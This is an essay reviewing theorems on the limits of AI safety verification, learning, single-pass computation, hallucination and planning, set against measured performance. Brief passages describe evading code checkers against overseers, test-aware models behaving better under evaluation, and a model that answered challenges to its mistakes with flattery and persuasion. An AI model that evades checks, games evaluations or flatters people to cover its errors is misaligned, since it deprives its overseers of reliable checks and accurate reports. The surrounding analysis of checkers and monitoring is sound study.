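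Melo and colleagues go too far when they say that halting makes a system's other properties decidable. A program that halts on every input can still have infinitely many inputs to check, so the input size must also be limited. They acknowledge that a decidable question may take too long to answer, and that the system may turn out to be misaligned.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that this escape is too narrow. He grants that one fixed, finite system can be checkable, but argues that AGI would need a guarantee for every finite configuration of hardware, and that a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot implies no algorithm can provide one. The paper presents this result as a trilemma, in which no verifier can be sound (it never certifies an unsafe system), complete (it certifies every safe one) and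 tractable (it finishes in polynomial time) all at once.

The trilemma has the same problem as the 2021 paper, because a company needs a guarantee for the machines it owns, not for every machine that could exist. The part of the trilemma about a single fixed system also depends on an unproved conjecture in complexity theory. Even if the whole trilemma holds, engineers can give up completeness and keep the other two properties. They would then reject some safe systems, which costs money but harms nobody directly.

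Self-modification is a better objection, because a proof that a system is safe may no longer apply once the system changes itself. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into a successor, and assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under some technical conditions, Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the change preserves its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can predict whether it will be safe after its next change.

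The paper's own example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. There, a program has the desired property if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule turns each program into one that answers only for the input 0, if at all. Anyone who knows that a program has the property now can predict that its successor won't. The undecidability comes entirely from programs whose present status is unknown. Under other rules, the stronger conclusion is true. Suppose "safe" means answering for the input 0, and each successor does with 0 what its predecessor did with 1. Knowing that the present version is safe then doesn't help predict whether the next one will be.

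Whether a safety proof still holds after a system modifies itself depends on which modifications the system can make. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem might not apply to a system permitted only a small, fixed set of changes, though this restriction would somewhat limit its self-improvement.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, gives an example of such a restriction. If a small change to a model's parameters can alter its behaviour by only a limited amount, all settings close enough to a known safe one are also safe. A verifier that accepts only those settings never accepts an unsafe change. When Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the verifier accepted about 35% of safe changes, though the guarantee depended on an estimate of how sensitive the model's behaviour was to parameter changes. By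 contrast, if safe and unsafe changes overlap in their features, a classifier that judges changes by those features can avoid all false acceptances only by rejecting everything. But the verifier approves only small steps around a point already known to be safe.

### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

In November 2026 the dispute moved to the code that AI assistants write. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads each program and decides whether to let it run. Every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

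Suppose the rule is "never open the safe". If a program breaks it, a checker can confirm the violation by running the program until the safe opens. A million steps of good behavior don't prove that a program complies, because it may open the safe on the next step. Pérez-Acle uses the HaltHarm construction to prove that a single procedure can eventually confirm every violation of this rule, but no procedure can approve every compliant program without also approving some violators.

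For two other rules, no procedure can confirm every violation either. The first, confidentiality, requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. The second requires it to answer every request eventually.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but many individual programs have short safety proofs. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Nobody can currently confirm that this program is safe, because that would require proving Goldbach's conjecture. But a gatekeeper does not need to approve it. The gatekeeper can approve a checkable set of programs that includes everything it must allow and nothing forbidden, and reject the rest. Linux already does this with small programs that extend its core, admitting only the ones its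 verifier can prove safe.

The theorem applies only if the programming language can express any computation with no fixed time limit, the rule concerns a program's behaviour and not its text, and every verdict needs checkable evidence. A time limit makes the questions decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for that long and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that on some programs, a checker that is always right must take roughly as long as the time limit, so running the program is close to the best possible method.

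Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, is less careful about scope. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain level of complexity. But the proof shows only that a verifier can't prove both that a behaviour is compliant and that its complexity exceeds the threshold. The obstacle is proving the complexity, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974, and compliance may still be easy to prove. For example, if the policy is that a car stays below 30 miles an hour, a checker can read the recorded speeds, however complex the recording.

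### What happened with 2.2 million random programs

Pérez-Acle also measured how often the problem arises. The experiment used 200,000 random programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a simple machine with three memory registers. A test ran each program for a set number of steps and approved it if nothing forbidden happened in that time. Pérez-Acle determined the right answers from facts that settle whether a program would ever do something forbidden, such as the program halting, returning to an earlier state or containing no forbidden instruction.

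Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those broke the rule within a few steps. Short tests missed some of the longer ones:

| Steps in the test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs wrongly approved |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |
| 128 or more | 0% |

Running the test for longer made no difference for confidentiality, where it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the wrongly rejected programs and found that every one published the same endless sequence under both secrets, but at different speeds, so the two reports never matched when the test stopped.

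Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical". The rates may make checkers look slightly better than they are, because the error counts leave out programs whose status no method could settle, and a checker would probably do worst on those. The rates also come from random strings of instructions, which are a poor guide to the code an AI writes.

A more important test is a program whose writer wants it to pass. Pérez-Acle wrote a program specifically against each of eight checkers, at eight different time limits. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right every time, while the seven that took shortcuts were always wrong. The reassuring rates for random programs therefore don't apply to an AI that might be trying to get code past its overseers.

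But an adversary gains much less from the theorem if the checker is sound, meaning that it approves a program only when it has proof that the program is safe. Pérez-Acle also wrote a program against each of four sound checkers. None of the four approved the program written against it, though none of those programs did anything forbidden. Undecidability guarantees that every sound checker will sometimes fail to approve a harmless program, but it never forces one to approve a dangerous program.

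Developers therefore have to choose between sometimes approving unsafe programs and sometimes rejecting safe ones. Tests of limited length and trained classifiers approve programs on incomplete evidence, so an adversary can exploit their mistakes. Sound checkers never approve an unsafe program, but they may reject so many useful ones that people stop using them. Nobody has a sound checker that would approve any useful large neural network under a broad rule such as "never harm anyone".

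### Viruses, kernels and compilers

A version of this argument arose earlier in computer security. In the mid-1980s Fred Cohen, who helped popularise the term "computer virus", proved that no program can detect every virus without error. His proof resembles the one for the halting problem.

Antivirus companies sold useful detectors despite Cohen's proof. These detectors compare files with known malware and watch running programs for suspicious behaviour. They miss some new viruses and occasionally block or remove harmless files. In April 2010 an update from the security company McAfee wrongly identified an essential part of Windows XP as a virus and disabled computers around the world. Cohen's proof means that some mistakes are unavoidable, but it can't be used to predict how many there will be or how serious.

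Device makers also came to depend less on detection. A modern phone runs each app in a sandbox that limits what it can access, so a malicious app that gets past the reviewers can do less damage. This history is encouraging for ordinary software, though people can usually clean up after a virus but may not be able to undo harm done by an AI.

Formal verification is closer to what people mean by proving an AI safe. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 of assembly code, with roughly 200,000 lines of proof. The original proof took about 20 person-years. It showed that the C code meets its specification, assuming that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct. *Neuro-Symbolic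 Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that researchers later extended the proof to confidentiality and integrity. So seL4 has a proof of a version of confidentiality, even though confidentiality is one of the rules for which Pérez-Acle proved that no general procedure exists.

CompCert, a verified compiler, addresses one of those assumptions. It translates C into machine instructions and comes with a proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. They found a few in CompCert too, but in parts the proof didn't cover. About six years of computer time spent testing the verified core turned up no wrong translations.

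Such systems have been rare because verifying them takes so much work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes this to the need to write proofs by hand, and AI is now removing that need. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines that wasn't written with verification in mind. The work took 102 days, produced about 1.6 million lines of proof, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

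The proof checker Rocq verified those 1.6 million lines, so nobody had to read them. This is a problem for another of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments, that an adequate supervisor must be as expressive as the system it supervises and so just as hard to certify. Rocq is much less capable than the agents that wrote the proof, but it can still catch their mistakes if they have to supply a proof with their work. People still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it depends on, which run to thousands of lines.

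The xv6 proof also bears on Assumption 2. A user can run any program in the kernel's sandbox, including one that nobody has examined, and the theorem guarantees that the program won't modify files except through those already open to it. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program would try to modify a file, but the guarantee holds either way, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that the attempt would fail.

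They acknowledge that their guarantee has limits. It doesn't ensure that the system ever responds, or that one program can't learn another's secrets. It also assumes that their model of the hardware is accurate. The model builds on the standard formal description of the processor, and the project found a bug in that description too.

### Whether only perfect guarantees are lost

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that 100% guarantees are unattainable because deductive systems have limits and because we don't know the axioms of the physical world. The first reason is weaker than they suggest, since the proofs about seL4 and xv6 have no error rate. The second is strong, because every proof about a machine is about a model of the machine, and the model can be wrong.

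Probabilistic guarantees are also hard to establish. Three million independent tests without a failure would give about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. If people used the system a billion times a day, that rate would still allow 1,000 failures daily. The estimate holds only for situations like those tested, and an AI that recognises a test may behave better during it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that benchmark scores can overstate safety.

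Both kinds of guarantee require someone to specify what the AI must not do. The 2021 theorem assumes such a specification in the form of an operation called HarmHumans(), Melo and colleagues assume a judge function, and Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation is a single well-defined event. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem would need a specification of harm, and nobody has written a complete one for an AI that gives medical advice or runs a business.

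## Proofs of limits on machine learning, set against measured performance

Other theorems concern what AI systems can learn and do, rather than whether anyone can check those systems. Researchers published these theorems in 2024 and 2025 and also predicted how well real systems would perform. Those predictions can now be tested against measurements.

### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues named their Ingenia theorem after a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. Ingenia works under ideal conditions, in which the data contain no errors, a suitable program exists, and any learning method is allowed, including ones nobody has invented yet.

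Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. The distribution D describes how likely each pair is. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to use samples from D to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ contains the ones a person might display in situation s, so |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of choosing a behaviour at random. Situation descriptions have maximum length n, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if five of 100 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, the program has to be right only slightly more than 5% of the time. Ingenia's method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

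Even so, van Rooij and colleagues argue that no method can do this in polynomial time, assuming a conjecture closely related to P ≠ NP. Their proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In this problem, a computer receives samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The problem guarantees that either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the computer has to determine which.

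Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, run the method on some samples, and test the resulting program on new ones. After enough repetitions, they would keep the most accurate program. If it did clearly better than chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, because otherwise no short program could do so well. If it didn't, there would almost certainly be no perfect predictor, because if one existed, the method would probably have found a program that did better than chance. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so it can't exist if that problem is intractable.

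Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to parts of cognition, including language, reasoning and problem-solving.

### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

The reduction gives the learner data that may have nothing to do with human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could learn well from human behaviour but fail on these data. It then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The proof works only if the method has to learn from every distribution that a fast program can sample, and the proof's appendix does require this. But then the theorem shows only that some easily computed functions are too hard to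 learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. For example, nobody expects to learn a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, from examples of its output.

Guerzhoy also applies the proves-too-much test. The mathematics stays the same if we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although neural networks have classified them well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

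Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function, so human behaviour must contain parts that no machine can learn. Guerzhoy replies that people do such calculations on paper, and a learner that sees the written steps has a much easier problem. Without those steps, the problem is unnatural. A person couldn't guess the output of a secret code either, so a machine's failure to do so wouldn't show that it falls short of human ability.

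Guerzhoy is right that the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues gives no lower bound on the difficulty of learning from people. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real problem must be at least as hard as the one in their model, because Ingenia's ideal conditions make the modeled problem easier. But they also made the modeled problem harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution.

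Van Rooij and colleagues' other defence is that existing systems seem human-like only in undemanding tests. This is partly true, since careful tests have exposed differences between AI and people. But they also tell anyone who finds an AI very human-like that the testing wasn't critical enough, which means no result could count against the prediction.

In 2026 two of them, van Rooij and Guest, restated the argument in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, but in a footnote to the preprint they allow that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks". They don't respond to Guerzhoy's objection.

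That is a large concession in a debate about risk, because a system could be dangerously good at a fairly well-circumscribed task, such as finding flaws in software, without resembling a person. Chess programs, for example, beat people without playing like them. The theorem concerns resemblance, but most people who worry about AI worry about capability.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues more broadly against claims of this kind. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing them is intractable, Guerzhoy argues, something exponentially unlikely must have happened here. The conclusion doesn't follow, because intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and a single success at one size doesn't contradict it. But the same point weakens the Ingenia theorem, since a result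 about growth doesn't establish how much computation it would take to build one AI for situations of the size that people face.

### Counting the steps in one pass

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that a language model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more computational steps than the model itself performs. A transformer represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a list of d numbers, and its attention mechanism compares every token with every other. For a text of N tokens, this takes about N²d steps, which Sikka and Sikka treat as the limit. Their Theorem 1 states that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, with n smaller than N, the model will unavoidably hallucinate, meaning it will give a false or baseless answer. The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that computers with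 more time can solve problems that computers with less time can't.

The paper got little attention until the press covered it months later. Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* described it as a claim that there is a hard limit on what agents can ever do.

The arithmetic doesn't support such a low ceiling. Sikka and Sikka found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. With N = 17 and d = 3,072, N²d is only about 890,000. The measured figure is some 120,000 times larger because, on a short prompt, most of the operations come from multiplying each token's numbers by the model's 3.2 billion parameters.

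One of their examples of an impossible task is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices by the usual method takes 100³, or a million, multiplications. But the prompt has to contain both matrices, which hold 20,000 numbers in total. Even with one token per number, N²d comes to about 1.2 trillion. Larger matrices don't help the argument, because the prompt grows along with the task. More generally, if n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N²d only when the prompt has more than d tokens.

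Another example is the task of listing every string of k tokens from a given set. With two tokens and k = 60, there are 2⁶⁰ strings, too many for the model, a person or a laptop to list. Calculating how many there are takes only 60 doublings, which give 1,152,921,504,606,846,976, but Sikka and Sikka say that a model can't answer that question correctly either.

They also consider an agent that has to check whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with every alternative would mean examining about 60 million billion routes, but the problem can be solved without doing that. A method published in 1962 finds the shortest route in roughly n²2ⁿ steps, or about 420 million for 20 cities, which is far less computation than the model performs on a 17-token prompt.

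These figures show that counting steps isn't enough to prove that a model can't multiply large matrices or plan routes in a single pass, though they don't prove that it can.

### What changes when the model writes out its working

A better argument for a limit on a single pass starts from the transformer's fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the model can do a lot of work at once, but it can't carry out a long series of steps in which each depends on the one before. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then shuffles the cups a thousand times. The obvious way to follow the ball is to go through the shuffles in order, and a model with 30 layers has far too few layers to do that. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that make this argument precise by comparing transformers with electronic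 circuits of fixed depth.

But a language model runs a new pass for every token it writes, and it can read what it has already written. Reasoning models use this to write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. If the Llama model wrote 100,000 tokens in its chain of thought, it would perform at least 640 trillion operations, about 6,000 times as many as it takes to read the 17-token prompt.

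Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this helps. The results depend on the number of intermediate tokens for an input of length n:

| Intermediate tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only those that fixed-depth circuits of a certain kind can solve |
| About log n | At most those that need very little memory, about log n bits |
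| Proportional to n | All those that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as following the ball |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the class P |

The main step in the proof shows that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. The construction uses a slightly idealised transformer, and the claim that some tasks need the extra tokens depends on unproved conjectures about circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them.

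Experiments suggest that it can, at least for small problems. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes tests on small transformers trained to combine long sequences of operations like the shuffles. With a chain of thought, the transformers were right every time, at every input length. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to chance. The paper also contains a proof that meaningless filler tokens can't replace the chain, so the content of the written steps matters, not just the extra computing time.

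This limit might help people who oversee AI. If a task needs many dependent steps and the model has no other tools, it has to write intermediate text, which people can inspect. The proof doesn't guarantee that this text will be readable or that it will accurately reflect what the model is trying to do.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape their theorem, partly because each pass still has the same limited complexity. But a model can complete a long calculation over many passes, just as a laptop's processor does by taking many small steps. Their stronger reason is that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves minimum lengths for the chain of thought in a simplified kind of transformer. To determine whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s, such a transformer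 needs a chain that grows in proportion to the string. The same is true of multiplying numbers and finding a median, according to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026). Long inputs therefore make some answers slow and expensive.

A model that can run programs avoids much of this computation. It can write ten lines of code that multiply two matrices and run them on an ordinary processor, so the computation that attention requires no longer matters. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems, and several models working together, can do more than one model alone. Their theorem therefore applies to a single model that answers immediately and without tools, which is not how people use AI agents.

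The same reply applies to their claim that one agent can't verify another's work because verification is often harder than the task. Verification is sometimes harder, but an agent can also require a proof and run a proof checker on it, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents did when they verified a kernel.

The remaining limit is the total time available. Any given system will have too little time for some tasks, but this is equally true of people and supercomputers.

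### Small errors and long puzzles

A model with time for a million steps might still make a mistake along the way. In 2023 Yann LeCun popularised the argument that this dooms language models that write one token after another. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, the probability that n steps are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a model completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

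The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody ever fixes one. Programmers usually discover a mistake when the code fails to run, and an AI agent can do the same. Repetition also helps. If five copies of the model attempt each step, the majority decides, and the copies make mistakes independently, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.001%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to 99%. Real copies of a model make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller in practice.

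There is some evidence that errors do build up. *Reasoning about Reasoning* mentions a 2026 study arguing that accuracy rises and then falls as the chain gets longer, and another that found longer chains go with lower accuracy in mathematics and science. The second finding is hard to interpret, because models also write more on harder questions.

The best-known evidence came from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length.

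On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around ten discs for models that had solved the smaller versions. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Sikka and Sikka cite the study in support of their theorem.

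Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the study had partly measured how much the models could write. The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, and some cut their answers short, writing that the full list of moves would be too long. Lawsen also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one.

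Lawsen is right that the largest puzzles exceed the output limit. At ten tokens a move, 15 discs need about 330,000 tokens. But ten discs need only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at that size. The models were bad at following a simple procedure over many steps. They were much better at writing the procedure as code, which is what most people would want here.

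A few months later, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a small language model had completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc puzzle. They gave each move to fresh copies of the model and accepted an answer once it led by enough votes. The result shows that a long chain of error-prone steps can be completed without an error. It doesn't show that the model could have planned the solution, because people supplied the strategy and decided how to divide up the task.

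### Ceilings that models have passed

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Models may write and run code while working on the problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

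This refutes Landymore's presentation of Sikka and Sikka's theorem as a low ceiling that models will never surpass. It doesn't refute Sikka and Sikka's advice to take extreme care before using language models on complex problems or where accuracy matters. Models solved the FrontierMath problems without contradicting the time hierarchy theorem, because solving them doesn't require more steps than a model with a long chain of thought and a computer can take.

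The Ingenia theorem is harder to judge against measured performance. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that mathematics is a well-circumscribed task and that a model may solve problems in ways no person would, so the result doesn't refute their claim that AI systems aren't human-like. But they also argued that machine learning can't feasibly produce human-level problem-solving, and anyone who relied on this in 2024 to predict that AI would stay weak at hard reasoning was proved wrong within two years. The part of the proof that still holds is about learning from arbitrary data, which nobody needs to do.

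The argument from compounding error has a more mixed record. The research organisation METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person takes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues put this length at about 50 minutes for the best model then available, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

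The philosopher Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that METR's data fit a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Agents are less reliable on longer tasks, and if the pattern holds, a model that succeeds half the time on a day's work will succeed a quarter of the time on two days' work. LeCun wrongly treated this as a reason why such models could never do long tasks. The failure rate can fall, and a tenfold reduction allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

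A plan with many steps is therefore harder for an AI to carry out than a short one, as it is for people. It would be unwise to rely on this for safety, because models have managed longer and longer tasks, and an agent can often try again after a failure.

### Whether models must make things up

Two proofs about hallucination are often cited together, but only one is very informative about real models. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct one. They number all the models in some class and all possible prompts. They then choose a "correct" answer to the first prompt that differs from the first model's answer, a correct answer to the second prompt that differs from the first two models' answers, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong on the prompt that shares its number and on every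 later prompt.

The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers only to contradict the models, with no connection to medicine, law or anything else a person might ask about. The same construction would show that every encyclopaedia and calculator hallucinates. The proof's definition of hallucination also includes answering "I don't know". The theorem puts no practical limit on how reliable a model can be on the questions people ask.

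In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, consider facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. A model that sees such a birthday only once in training has little basis for telling the true date from a false one. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, provided its probabilities match the data well and it doesn't decline to answer.

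The last condition shows how to avoid the problem, since a model can say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess because most tests reward guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, even guessing a birthday at random is worthwhile, since the guess will be right about once in 365 times. They suggest subtracting points for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

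OpenAI published an example along with the paper, using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The two models gave about the same number of correct answers, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong ones.

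These figures are from 2025, and no single number describes hallucination today, because the rate depends on the questions, on whether the model can look things up, and on how readily it leaves a question unanswered. Models still hallucinate. Fortune (2026) reported concerns that invented references in medical papers could end up in the guidelines that doctors and nurses use to decide on treatment. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged an AI's mistakes. The model often tried to persuade them rather than correct itself, using flattery among other techniques, and it did so more the harder they pushed back.

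Kalai and colleagues' theorem describes a weakness that is real but not permanent. Developers can reduce it by training models to admit ignorance, though such models will answer fewer questions. The weakness matters most where nobody checks the answer. A model that invents a reference can still do excellent mathematics, where a proof checker or a failed calculation exposes many of its mistakes.

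## Complexity bounds on planning

Someone who accepts that AI models can finish long tasks might still doubt that any machine could plan well enough to outwit humanity. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal, and complexity theorists have proved that the general forms of this problem are extremely hard to solve. Their theorems apply to any planner that works by computation, including a team of people with computers.

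### Stacking blocks

STRIPS, a standard model of planning from 1971, describes a situation as a list of conditions, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. For example, moving block A from the table onto block B requires that nothing is on top of either block. Afterwards, A is on B and no longer on the table, and B no longer has a clear top.

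*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that determining whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE reduces to it in polynomial time.

One half of the proof shows that a planner needs little memory. With n conditions there are at most 2ⁿ situations, and a plan never needs to visit the same one twice, so any solvable problem has a plan of fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To find out whether N steps are enough to get from one situation to another, the planner tries each situation as a halfway point and checks, by the same method, whether N/2 steps are enough for each half. It reuses the same memory for each check. Since N halves each time, the planner stores only about n situations at once, though the search may take an extremely long time.

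The other half of the proof turns any Turing machine with a limited tape into a planning problem. The conditions record which symbol is in each square, where the head is and which rule comes next. Three actions carry out each step of the machine, and the goal is a condition that becomes true only if the machine accepts. A fast method for every planning problem would therefore quickly answer any question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory.

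Many planning problems are much easier than these ones that simulate computers. Bylander found a polynomial-time method for problems in which each action changes only one condition and no precondition requires anything to be false. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks is of this type. A planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. With ten blocks, the 110 conditions in Bylander's encoding have about 10³³ combinations, but only about 59 million describe arrangements that could exist, and getting from any arrangement to any other takes at most 18 moves. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but a planner can avoid this difficulty by accepting a few extra moves.

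A small change to the rules can make planning hard again. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) disproves one of Bylander's conjectures by showing that planning is still PSPACE-complete when each action changes one condition and has at most two preconditions, if preconditions can require a condition to be false.

Even so, *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that planning programs work well in many fields. Bylander attributed this to people analysing each field and writing methods that exploit its structure. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions a more general program, which translates planning problems into logical formulas. For a satellite problem with 989,250 possible actions, the formula had nearly 70 million clauses. The program solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a guess.

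Bylander also observed that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. People make plans, so they must be doing something easier than solving every possible planning problem, and a machine could do the same.

### Planning without full information

STRIPS assumes that the planner knows the situation exactly and that actions always have the expected effects. A Markov decision process drops the second assumption. It models a world that moves between states partly at random and partly in response to the planner's actions, with rewards along the way. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the difficulty depends on what the planner can see. A planner that always knows the current state can compute the best policy in polynomial time. If it sees only clues, as a doctor sees symptoms and not the disease, the problem is PSPACE-complete,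 even for a limited number of steps. A full plan then needs a response to every possible history of clues, and with two possible clues at each step there are about a million billion histories after 50 steps. With no clues at all, the plan is a single list of actions, and the problem is only NP-complete.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that a planner with partial information probably couldn't follow an optimal policy efficiently, even with unlimited time to prepare.

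Planning is easy for someone who always knows the state, yet hard for Bylander's planner, who also knows everything. This is because the two problems describe the world differently in their input. A Markov decision process lists its states one by one, and the polynomial bound is relative to the length of that list, whereas n conditions in STRIPS can describe 2ⁿ states.

In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that a harder version of the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The later journal article, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, explains that the result assumes no fixed limit on the number of steps and a planner with only probabilistic information about the state. With a fixed limit, a computer could in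 principle try every plan.

The undecidability result also applies to planners that value later rewards less than earlier ones, but it matters little in practice. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, everything after the first 1,000 steps makes up at most about 0.004% of the possible total. A planner can ignore those steps and still come very close to the best result, though it can't always determine whether the best result is just above or just below an exact threshold.

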